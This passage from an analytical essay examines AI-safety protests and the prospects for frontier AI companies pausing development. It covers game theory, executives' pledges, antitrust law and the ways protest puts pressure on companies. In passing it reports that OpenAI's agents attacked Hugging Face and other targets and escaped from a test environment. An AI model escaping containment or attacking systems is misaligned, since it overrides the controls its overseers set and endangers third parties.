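Anthropic has gone further than this without waiting for its rivals. In September 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, committed it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who have much the same access as employees and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. The company also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI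 guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. He also announced an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to help improve later ones.

A mutual halt needs several companies to act, and a binding ban or a treaty needs governments. One chief executive can make the conditional pledge immediately, but it takes effect only if the other companies join in.

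Guido Reichstadter's demand that Anthropic stop work regardless of what its rivals do is harder to classify. Anthropic could grant it immediately and alone. But he wants Anthropic to stop so that nobody builds a superintelligence, and Anthropic can't promise that nobody will.

### Why a company might not stop alone

In a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic gave the usual objection to a pause by one company, that it "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that the world lacks. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, agrees, and points to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month halt. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

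Amodei called his six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure, a company that stopped for a year would fall well behind. Its customers would move to better models, and some of its researchers would probably leave. A company that profits from the race has an obvious interest in believing this, but the problem would remain even if its managers were sincerely worried.

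Suppose three equally strong companies share a market worth 30 points. Companies that race split the 30 points, and a company that stops while others race gets nothing. If all three stop, each keeps selling its existing models and gets 10 points. Each company that races also adds to the danger of a catastrophe, which takes 4 points from every company, racing or not.

| Companies racing | Each racing company gets | Each stopped company gets |
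|---|---|---|
| Three | 10 − 12 = −2 | |
| Two | 15 − 8 = 7 | 0 − 8 = −8 |
| One | 30 − 4 = 26 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| None | | 10 |

If both its rivals are racing, a company gets −2 points by racing and −8 by stopping. Stopping makes everyone a little safer, but the company loses 10 points of business and avoids only 4 points of danger. Its rivals each go from −2 to 7. If one rival has already stopped, racing still scores higher than stopping, 7 to −4, and if both have stopped, it scores higher by 26 to 10. So all three companies race and get −2 each, although they could have had 10 each by stopping together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

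Now suppose a company promises to stop if both of the others do. If either rival keeps racing, the company does too and gets −2, so it is no worse off than without the promise. If all three make the promise and keep it, each gets 10. Once two companies have promised, the third gets 10 if it stops and −2 if it races. It can no longer get 26 by racing while the others stand still, because they would start again.

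But if only one company makes the pledge, everyone still gets −2, so a chief executive who expects no other company to make it neither gains nor loses by pledging.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that everyone can see who has stopped. A company that secretly carried on while its rivals kept their word would get 26 points. If the others caught it at once and went back to racing, it would get −2. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 26(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, which is less than the 10 points for honesty only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. A company that thinks its rivals are less likely than that to be caught cheating needs some way to inspect them.

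In its June essay, Anthropic asked for systems that would let companies confirm that others had stopped and that nobody was using the slowdown to "jump ahead in secret", according to Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. Inspecting a training run is harder than counting missiles, because the same computers can train a new model or serve customers using an old one. Scientific American noted that the size of the computing infrastructure complicates any effort to monitor a slowdown. That size may also help inspectors, since a giant data centre is difficult to hide.

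There are also more than three developers. Suppose a fourth company, perhaps in China, refuses to stop. If all four race, each gets 7.5 − 16 = −8.5. If the original three stop, the fourth takes the whole market and leaves them with −4 each, so they still do better by stopping. This assumes the fourth company is no more dangerous than the others. If a careless company in the lead added more than 8.5 points of danger, the three would do better to keep racing. Anthropic raised this concern when it warned that a slowdown could let "the least cautious actors" catch up.

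Open-weight developers create another difficulty because they publish their models for anyone to download and modify. Even if these developers stop, people who already have the models can keep improving them. A pledge between three companies in San Francisco and London wouldn't bind those people, many of whom are far from the offices where protesters demand it.

### What the chief executives have said

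Demis Hassabis didn't publicly answer when Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet demanded a conditional pledge during their fast outside Google DeepMind in September 2025. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate for a pause if all the other big companies were willing to join. "I think so," he replied, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the journalist Robert Wright. He added that "it was always my dream" for companies to collaborate scientifically as artificial general intelligence approached.

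Chang's question closely matched the hunger strikers' demand. But when Hassabis answered "I think so," he was describing what he would advocate, and he did not commit DeepMind to anything. Campaigners could fairly say that he supported a pause in principle, as they did at their February march, but not that he had made the pledge.

Anthropic came closer in June, when it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers did so and systems existed to verify that they had stopped. The pledge depends on verification systems that don't exist yet, and "expect" leaves the company room to change its mind.

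In July Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, the frontier laboratories could coordinate a slowdown, Semafor reported. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that the rules would cover frontier models from any country, open or closed. In principle, his plan addressed two of the gaps in the three-company example, but an American body would have trouble enforcing it in China.

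Later that month Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios. The AI company employees who petitioned Washington that month wanted to be able to slow down later, with outside support, but they were not asking for a halt either. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune after talking to many of them.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei went further in one way, because he wanted companies to slow down now. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling more powerful ones. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argued that an extra year or two of safety research could therefore greatly reduce the risk. But he wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman, Elon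 Musk and Hassabis all agreed the same day.

By late November, the difference between slowing down and pausing was clearer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because the world would lose its benefits. He said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on the danger of AI rather than on what rivals do, and Anthropic would decide when the condition had been met.

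In the 14 months after the DeepMind fast, executives became much more willing to talk about slowing down, but none of the three made the plain promise that Trazzi had asked Hassabis for.

### Whether protest changed their minds

Amodei said he wrote his September essay because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets. He did not cite protest as a reason. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026) noted that the essay also came a few days after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. The US government's June freeze on Anthropic's most powerful models prompted Hassabis's July proposal, and he called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

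Executives have good reason not to credit protesters even when they deserve it, since doing so would invite more protests. Their silence is therefore only weak evidence that protests had no effect. But the alternative explanations are strong, because an employee petition and a serious security failure would worry the head of an AI company even without protests.

The hunger strike may have helped spread the conditional question before Chang asked it. She could easily have thought of it herself, because it is the natural follow-up when a chief executive blames the competition. Nothing on the public record shows where she got it.

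### The antitrust lawsuit

Companies that agree to a mutual halt also risk violating American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification. A deal between rivals to limit output is a standard example, and an agreement to stop building new models closely resembles one.

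Safety may not be a sufficient defense either. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, refusing to accept that competition itself could be the problem. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI more leniently because its risks fall on so many outsiders, but a company's lawyers won't want to spend years litigating the question.

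The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. A company that pauses by itself under public pressure has made no agreement and is fairly safe. A formal deal between companies is the riskiest option. Companies could instead each sign a contract with the same auditor, who would test models and order pauses. This would still tie each company's output to its rivals' results. Companies would want notice, inspections and penalties to make the pause work, but Felstead points out that these features would help prove in court that they had an agreement.

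On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claimed that the executives' public statements amounted to an illegal deal to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs hope to represent subscribers across the country. They accept that any company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

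The suit's weakness is that praising an idea isn't the same as agreeing to carry it out. Amodei's essay said that some kinds of coordination would need government support, which suggests that he didn't think he had already arranged them. Matching conditional pledges would give the plaintiffs a better case. If one company publicly offers to stop when its rivals stop, and they publicly say the same, a court could see an offer and an acceptance. Protesters designed their demand for such pledges to get around competition between the companies, but meeting it might expose the companies to antitrust liability.

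Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or "at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would not necessarily allow the companies to agree to a halt. According to Huamani, Altman replied on social media that OpenAI saw no need to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before it started reassuring the public. Both can be right, since companies can improve their own safeguards today but might need legal protection to limit what they build.

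The waiver had little support in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside the antitrust laws. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and said people should take Amodei "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". A freeze that keeps companies in their current positions benefits the leading company, even if that company is sincere.

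Felstead's preferred solution was for Congress to require companies to stop when their models reach specified levels of capability. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. He thought this was the least likely solution in the near term.

### How a government differs

A government can make rules for every developer on its territory, including those that don't want to slow down. It can also negotiate with a hostile government and send inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. Anthropic can't promise the Chinese government that OpenAI will halt development if a Chinese laboratory does the same. The White House has more to offer, and in September it agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

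Governments can also abandon their commitments. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. But withdrawal required six months' notice and a public explanation, while a company can usually change a voluntary promise whenever its managers like.

Voters can remove a government that ignores them, so politicians have a reason to care how many people march. A company has to please its customers, investors and staff, and most of the people superintelligence might kill are none of these. Votes only reach a voter's own government, however. A protester in London can vote against a British government that does nothing about DeepMind, but can't vote in the United States, where OpenAI is based.

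Companies can often decide much faster than governments. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment again in September, the company said within a week that it was pausing training for a second time, Fortune reported. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Yet the government's June order froze Anthropic's models overnight, though negotiating their release took two and a half weeks, partly because there were no established rules.

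Governments can bind companies but may choose not to. On 29 September President Trump had six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sign a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord asks for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, but leaves the companies to police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

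### Civil disobedience against a private company

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change "the law or policies of the government". Protesters don't have to break the law they object to, so someone can trespass to protest against a war. Rawls saw civil disobedience as a way of addressing fellow citizens and appealing to the majority's sense of justice, and he thought that interfering with other people's liberties would obscure the message.

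Under this definition, Stop AI's blockades were civil disobedience when they were meant to persuade the public, through a trial and press coverage, that the law should stop OpenAI. Stop AI's other plan, to keep blocking the gate until the company gave in, fits the definition poorly because it would have stopped the work directly, without persuading the public.

Later philosophers have found Rawls's account of civil disobedience too narrow. Kimberley Brownlee points out that people also break the law to oppose decisions by banks, trade unions and private universities. She argues that these protests can count as civil disobedience because they usually challenge the legal system that allows those decisions. Robin Celikates includes attempts to change institutions as well as laws, and argues that protest needs some confrontation because purely symbolic acts are easy to ignore. On either view,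 a blockade of OpenAI can qualify, though neither philosopher shows that it would work.

The American civil rights movement used both approaches. The students who sat at Woolworth's lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960 wanted something the shop could grant, and it began serving Black customers there that July, four years before federal law required it. Each counter that changed was a gain, even if the café next door stayed segregated. When one AI company stops, however, people are still in danger from its competitors.

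*AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026) reports that supporters of Wynd Kaufmyn, whom San Francisco jailed over the OpenAI blockade, have called her the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk". Parks's protest also began on a private company's property, a bus in Montgomery, Alabama. After months of boycott, the bus company announced in April 1956 that it would stop enforcing segregation, but the city went to court and forced it to continue. Segregation on the buses ended that December, after federal courts struck down the laws requiring it. If the comparison holds, Kaufmyn's best hope was always a change in the law, and she reached much the same conclusion when she turned her attention to San Francisco's legislators.

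### Marching on the legislature

The case for protesting at legislatures is strong. Only a law can bind a company that refuses to stop, and it would also remove most of the antitrust risk for companies that are willing to. Several chief executives say they want regulation, so campaigners who picket them may be protesting in the wrong place. A crowd of voters that a company would ignore can also frighten a politician.

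PauseAI replies that protests at company offices can help to produce those laws. In a statement after its February march, it called public support for a pause from the chief executives "the first step towards binding international regulation". A minister can easily dismiss a few hundred marchers as ignorant of the technology, but would find it harder to dismiss the head of DeepMind. Campaigners may also doubt that the companies will push hard for laws that would cost them money unless somebody keeps reminding them of what they said.

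On 10 August 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to ask them to pause AI development. Sanders (2026) quoted a promise from each company and told them to "stand by your words." Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause scaling up its models if its safety procedures couldn't keep pace. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI had promised to stop development if AI reached a "critical" level of danger without adequate safeguards.

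None of these promises depended on what rivals did, so the companies couldn't use competition as an excuse for breaking them. But each company judged for itself whether it had reached the threshold. Sanders insisted that they had, citing the escaped agents and the first use of AI to create new viruses, but they didn't have to agree. The letter arrived in a week when one of the three companies had already paused some work, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026).

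Senator Sanders asked the companies for something that Congress could order, presumably because he didn't have the votes, and he ended his letter by warning that the Senate would act if they didn't. On 3 September, the day OpenAI released its newest model, Astra, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. He was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

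Most Republicans have followed Trump in opposing such rules, though Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon. Even if the bill passed, it couldn't stop a laboratory in another country, so it would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

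## How protest puts pressure on a company

Congress could order an AI company to stop, but protesters can only make it more expensive or uncomfortable for the company to keep refusing. In *Local Struggles* (2012), the political scientist Joseph Luders asked why some white Southerners fought the civil rights movement fiercely while others cautiously made concessions. He thought they were all weighing two costs.

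A company tends to concede when continued protest would cost it more (the disruption cost) than granting the demand (the concession cost). Managers have to estimate both costs, so a protest can work by making them fear losses that haven't happened yet.

Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, applied the model to Northern Ireland in the 1960s. They set out the four responses it predicts:

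| | Conceding is cheap | Conceding is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| The protest costs little | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out |
| The protest costs a lot | Accommodator: gives in | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

Google behaved much like a conformer, a company that follows industry norms, over its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A few dozen protesters did it little harm, and publishing promptly would have done little harm either, so it had no strong reason to do anything unusual. It published its first document as late as OpenAI had with Deep Research. If that reading is right, campaigners might get faster reports by changing what is normal in the industry, even without seriously threatening any one company.

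### One picket, two demands

If a weekly picket costs an AI company $20,000 each time in security, distracted staff and press work, and its managers expect the picket to last a year, they can expect refusing the protesters' demands to cost about $1 million. These figures are invented.

| Demand | Cost of refusing | Cost of conceding | Gain from conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | $1 million | $300,000 | $700,000 |
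| Halt frontier development for a year | $1 million | $5 billion | A loss of $4.999 billion |

The same protest should be enough to get the company to agree to the report, but not to the halt. To win the halt this way, protesters would need a picket that cost the company 5,000 times as much, and making more noise would not achieve that.

The example assumes that the protesters go home once the company publishes the report. But PauseAI wants a pause, and a manager could reasonably expect the group to come back the following week with its next demand. If the managers think publishing has less than a 30% chance of ending the picket, the expected saving falls below $300,000 and they should refuse even the report. A group that wants only the report can therefore offer the company a better deal than one that treats it as a first step.

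In 2025, Guido Reichstadter called on Anthropic to either stop work or explain itself in person. Explaining would have taken little effort, far less than stopping, but one man in a folding chair did the company very little harm, and companies don't usually send their chief executive out to answer a protester.

### Beliefs as well as costs

Luders's model doesn't require anyone to change their mind. In 1963, while a boycott was hurting shops in Birmingham, Alabama, the property tycoon Sidney Smyer led the white business elite's push for integration. "I'm still a segregationist," he said that May, according to ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*.

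Turner and De Fazio found a minister who didn't fit the model. William Craig, Northern Ireland's home affairs minister, banned civil rights marches in Derry in November 1968, although the police hadn't advised it. Protests and pressure from London were making it politically damaging to refuse the movement's demands, but loyalist supporters would have punished him for conceding, so the model predicts that he would vacillate. Instead, he held out, lost his cabinet post and went on opposing the movement for years.

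Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model should also count emotional and ideological costs. That is sensible, but it makes the model harder to test, because anyone can explain a surprising refusal afterwards by assuming a large enough emotional cost.

At the AI companies, executives' beliefs could make them either more or less willing to do what protesters ask. Dario Amodei has said that human-level AI could help cure most mental illness, so for him a halt would mean giving up medical benefits as well as money. He has also said that AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing down. Protesters may therefore have more influence on an executive like him by arguing about the danger than by making his office unpleasant to work in.

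### Interrupted work

The lunch counter sit-ins of 1960 hurt shops directly. Protesters in Greensboro occupied seats that paying customers wanted, and other shoppers stayed away. A Woolworth's manager put the store's losses at about $200,000 and said its profits for the year had halved. Across the South, sit-ins tended to succeed where white opposition was weak and Black shoppers had economic leverage.

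OpenAI doesn't serve its customers at its Mission Bay office, so people using ChatGPT wouldn't notice if protesters chained the door shut. Few of the AI protests have stopped any work.

Taxpayers also bear part of the cost. When someone blocks a door, the company calls the police, and the city pays for the officers, the court and the jail. Those bills may annoy city officials, but the officials can't grant the protesters' demand.

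A bigger, more persistent blockade would cost the company more, but it would need many people willing to go to jail. In December 2026, Pho observed that AI safety advocates were less open to drastic measures than their sense of urgency would suggest. Their reluctance is understandable, since Honeywell kept making weapons for seven years after the biggest blockade of its headquarters.

Protesters can hurt a company more by delaying its projects than by blocking its doors. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) studied the German movement against genetic engineering in the 1980s. Activists used building and environmental rules to hold up drug factories, giving residents ready-made objection forms and filing lawsuits. In the state of Hesse, a Green minister blocked permits for the drug company Hoechst until a new government restored them. Hoechst waited at least four years for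 approval in Frankfurt, while a rival in conservative Bavaria got approval for an expansion within months.

One executive told the researchers that, as a rule of thumb, overspending a drug's development budget by half cut its total return by 10%, while launching it a year late cut the return by 30%. Frontier AI is at least as much of a race, but OpenAI doesn't need a new permit each time it trains a model. New data centres usually need planning permission, so protesters who want to cause delays would probably have more effect at a planning hearing than at a company's headquarters.

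### Customers and reputation

Boycotts rarely cut a company's sales, although the people who call for them usually hope they will. *Do Boycotts Work?*, from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, quotes Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, as saying that a typical boycott "doesn't have much impact on sales revenue". Many supporters never follow through, and some who do weren't customers before the boycott.

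Opponents of a boycott may buy more of the company's products. When the head of Goya Foods praised President Trump in 2020, some shoppers boycotted its beans and others bought more of them. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* describes research on such counter-campaigns, known as "buycotts". In Goya's case, the extra buying outweighed the boycott.

Yet companies often give in. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied why some boycotted companies concede and others don't, using boycotts of large listed companies that five American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of 144 companies, 53 (37%) conceded something, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. The Kellogg School of Management, where King works, gives a success rate of about 25% for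 133 boycotts of 177 companies in the same period. The rates probably differ because the samples do.

Heavy press coverage made a company more likely to concede, and a company whose reputation was already declining was especially likely to do so. An earlier fall in sales made no significant difference. King concluded that managers worry more about their company's reputation than its revenue.

Campaigners can influence how much press coverage they get. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, found that a boycott led by a large organisation got more than ten times as much further coverage as one led by an informal group. Once he allowed for differences between the targets, adding a public demonstration roughly doubled the coverage. Celebrity support increased it even more. The most admired companies also attracted far more coverage than companies outside *Fortune*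 magazine's reputation ranking, presumably because their troubles make a better story.

A few hundred people in the street can't hurt OpenAI's sales, but they can give a reporter a reason to write about the company's broken promises. This is probably the best case for marching past an AI company's office. The tactic only works if the reporter includes the promises, and the coverage of PauseAI's mock trial barely did.

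Companies can protect their reputation without conceding to protesters. McDonnell and King studied 221 boycotts and found that the targets responded with more announcements about their own good conduct. These announcements dilute the criticism without answering it, and the company doesn't have to acknowledge the protesters. AI companies have plenty of material for such announcements because they all publish safety research. A company could truthfully announce a new safety programme on the day of a protest without meeting the protesters' demand.

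Steps that companies take to look responsible can sometimes help later campaigners. Between 1993 and 2009, the share of large American companies with a board committee on social responsibility rose from about 13% to 28%, according to Kellogg Insight. Companies often set up these committees for appearances, but the committees also give the next activists somebody to write to. PauseAI has used Google's Seoul commitments in a similar way.

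A boycott is easiest to join when people have a convenient substitute, and ChatGPT users can switch to a rival in a few clicks. People angry about OpenAI's Pentagon contract can therefore leave easily, and OpenAI can win them back by changing the contract. Some did leave, and Sam Altman soon made a small concession.

A boycott of ChatGPT is nearly useless for people who want a pause. Most customers who quit will presumably move to Claude or Gemini, and their money will pay for frontier development at Anthropic or Google instead. A boycott of all three would avoid this, but people would have to give up chatbots altogether, which is a much bigger sacrifice than switching.

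Large customers could matter more, as INFACT found when it targeted hospital orders for General Electric's scanners. Governments are also large customers, and in a 2016 commentary for Fortune, two boycott researchers wrote that boycotts can reduce a company's government contracts, especially when they attract a lot of publicity. This would help campaigners against military AI less, since the Pentagon is unlikely to cancel a contract because protesters object to its work.

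### Employees and recruits

The closest thing to a precedent for protests at AI companies is the campaign against a new technology that German drug companies were developing. Weber and colleagues studied its effects inside six of these companies by interviewing 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists, and reading company documents and 295 newspaper articles. The activists had little obvious power over the firms. They had no seats on the boards, they didn't organise a successful consumer boycott, and a 1990 German law permitted most of what they opposed.

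The activists didn't persuade the staff either. Executives fought the movement in public and rejected it in private. But many of the scientists cared about being seen as people who healed the sick, and their neighbours had come to think they were doing something sinister. A former head of research said some of them "did not tell their kids what they worked on", because the children's teachers would criticise it. Scientists who might have pushed for biotechnology decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

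The protests also gave a new argument to people who had other reasons to object. Several of the companies made both chemicals and drugs, and their chemists competed with the biologists for money and status. An executive who wanted the budget for a chemical plant could now cite the public's ethical concerns, whether or not he shared them.

In 1988, Hoechst's board decided to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany, and a $37 million plant in Frankfurt sat idle. Two companies that focused on drugs, Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim, continued their biotechnology work and brought products to market. Their boards had more people with medical training, who thought biotechnology was the future of their business.

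Weber and colleagues credit this difference largely to the unity of the boards. That is hard to confirm with only six companies, especially since the two Boehringers were also in more conservative places where fewer people protested. Some of the research continued, and Bayer set up production in Berkeley, California, where German protesters couldn't easily follow it.

OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the Boehringers. Nearly everyone there works on AI or on selling it, so they have no equivalent of a chemicals division to compete for the money. Google has many other businesses whose managers might welcome some of DeepMind's budget, but it has put AI into so many of its products that DeepMind's failure would hurt most of them.

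Some AI company staff already share the protesters' fear, as the employees' petition of July 2026 showed, which is a weakness the drug companies lacked. Researchers who can train frontier models are also scarce. Suppose that, in the invented example above, the picket leads five researchers to resign and each costs $10 million to replace. The cost of refusing rises from $1 million to $51 million. That is many times what the safety report would cost, enough for the protesters to win it, but only about 1% of the cost of a halt.

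Bad publicity can damage a company's culture and its recruitment, according to Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*. For AI companies, recruits may be easier to persuade than employees. A student with several job offers can turn one down without losing much, while an employee who quits may have to give up colleagues, a salary and shares. The campus walkouts of October 2026 reached people who were about to choose between job offers.

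Shares that Anthropic's employees haven't yet earned give them a reason to stay. But after the stock market launch, those who already own shares will be able to sell them, and someone with a few million dollars can more easily afford to quit over a moral objection.

*Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reported that AI researchers joined the crowd outside Anthropic on the day of the launch. Jacob Coxon, who was there, had already resigned from the company. His case shows a worried employee becoming a protester, but it is harder to observe protests making employees worried. Some staff reportedly expressed sympathy for the hunger strikers, but this puts no pressure on a company until someone refuses an assignment or leaves.

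The evidence that protest puts pressure on a company is better for narrow demands. In 2018, for example, Google employees wanted the company to drop one piece of work, a Pentagon drone contract, and they could carry on with their own jobs once it had.

Resignations could also backfire. The researchers most likely to leave after talking to a hunger striker are those who worry most about safety, and they may be the ones arguing for caution in meetings. If they leave, the company spends more on recruitment but has fewer people to object when it cuts a test short.

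### Investors

Shareholders can sell their shares, which lowers the price, or they can vote to change what the company does. Protesters can hope to influence either decision.

Researchers measure the first effect with an event study. They use how a company's shares usually move with the market to predict how they should have moved around the date of a protest, then compare the prediction with what happened. King did this for 177 boycotted companies and found that their shares fell an average of 0.46% below the expected level when campaigners announced the boycott. The size of the group behind the boycott, celebrity involvement and demonstrations made no significant difference to that first reaction.

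According to the Kellogg School of Management's summary, the shares then fell by an average of 0.7% for each day of national coverage. King's results are less dramatic. Shares rose very slightly on an average day of later coverage, but each earlier article made the reaction to the next one about 0.7 percentage points worse, so only companies that stayed in the news for a long time suffered much.

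King's earlier work on protests in general covered 342 of them, all against listed American companies and reported by the *New York Times* between 1962 and 1990. Over the 26 trading days around a protest, the target's shares did about 1% worse than expected. The shortfall was 0.4% when the researchers left out protests that coincided with other big company news. A loss this small can still be a lot of money at a huge company, but managers see bigger share price movements in an ordinary week.

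Protests about the treatment of workers or customers lowered share prices by roughly four to six percentage points more than protests about other subjects, probably because a company can't run without workers and customers. The size of the crowd had no clear effect. Share prices fell less at companies that the newspaper had already covered heavily, since investors had less to learn from a protest.

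These findings are discouraging for people who protest over the risk of extinction from AI. The possibility that superintelligence might kill everyone gives traders no special reason to sell shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, because no one would be alive to profit from the sale. AI companies are also among the most closely watched in the world. Wilkins noted during Reichstadter's fast that Anthropic had recently raised about $13 billion.

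Protesters blocked Anthropic's doors on 19 November, its first day of trading, but the method can't show whether they affected the share price. It needs data on how the shares normally behave, and King's earlier work used a record of 239 trading days. Anthropic's shares had no such record, so nobody could separate the effect of four arrests from the effects of everything else that moves a new share. A similar test will have to wait until about the end of 2027.

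At the launch, investors were willing to buy the shares despite Anthropic's own warning about the danger to humanity, so a protester outside with the same warning on a placard wasn't telling them anything new.

Shareholder voting offers activists even less leverage. Anthropic's founders and a trust control the deciding votes, so outside shareholders could all vote for a pause and still lose. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet. Activists could buy a few shares and speak at an annual meeting, as the German campaigners did, and the press might report it. But to change company policy, they would have to persuade the few people who control the votes.

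Founders' control of shareholder votes gives protesters one advantage. These founders can't claim, as a chief executive with ordinary shareholders can, that shareholders would sack anyone who halted development, so protesters can fairly hold them responsible for the decision.

### Why success rates may mislead

King's figures do not reliably predict that AI companies will give in to a quarter or a third of demands. The sample includes only boycotts that reached the national press, and unreported ones presumably failed more often. Experienced campaigners also pick targets they expect to yield. If they choose well, boycotts will look powerful even when they add only a little pressure on a company that was already wavering.

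King checked whether the choice of targets had distorted his results on share prices and press coverage. Companies with high reputations were more likely to face a boycott, as were companies that had faced one before, but correcting for this barely changed his findings. However, such a correction can only account for what researchers can measure. It would miss, for example, an organiser who picked a company after hearing that its chief executive was embarrassed about a policy.

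The demands in these studies were also mostly smaller. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition objected to a Toyota advertisement that showed a Black man with the company's logo in gold on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses, which it could do while continuing to make cars.

Campaigners demanding a halt to AI development can't pick out a vulnerable company, as INFACT did among the weapons makers, because only a few companies build frontier AI and all of them are committed to it. For a demand like publishing a report on time, PauseAI could look for the company most likely to comply.

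King has also suggested that companies may increasingly do better to wait out boycotts, which have become so common that public attention soon moves to the next one. Campaigners who can return every month therefore have an advantage over those who can stage only one spectacular protest.

### Pressure on a military base

Three of the four ways of hurting a company hardly apply to an air base like Greenham Common. A base has no customers or share price, and its staff can't easily resign because many are serving soldiers. The fourth way, interrupting the work, mostly annoyed the police and sentries.

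A military base depends on a budget and on ministers who have to win elections. Protest can use that dependence, as it did in Northern Ireland. On 5 October 1968, police in Derry beat civil rights marchers with batons in front of an Irish television crew. Viewers in Britain were appalled, and the British government pressed the government in Belfast to make reforms. Within seven weeks, Belfast had promised fairer allocation of public housing and an ombudsman for complaints, though it still refused to give everyone an equal vote in local elections.

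The marchers had made it harder for their own government to refuse them by reaching another government that it couldn't ignore. The women at Greenham needed British voters to put similar pressure on ministers, and at the 1983 election the voters didn't. A company can lose customers and staff at any time, so protesters don't have to wait for an election. But a newly elected government that supports the protesters can close a base however much that hurts the people who work there, while a company's managers always have to consider the company's survival.

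Campaigners can also pressure companies to change what a government does. *Social Movement Targeting and Policy Outcomes*, by Banerjee, Young and Schwartz, examines how the American government distributed anti-poverty money in the South between 1965 and 1968. They argue that Black activists got results by disrupting the businesses that opposed the programme, although most scholars and activists would have advised them to target officials.

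Boycotts have made American companies cut their political donations, and have made politicians return more of the money. The students who occupied OpenAI's lobbying office in August 2026 were trying something similar. Cancelling a donation costs an AI company far less than cancelling a model, so by Luders's reasoning a fairly small protest could win that concession.

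## Effects on public opinion and on other campaigners

When Stop AI's members chain a door shut, people may also change their minds about PauseAI, which was not involved. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, in which a more extreme group raises or lowers support for moderate groups.

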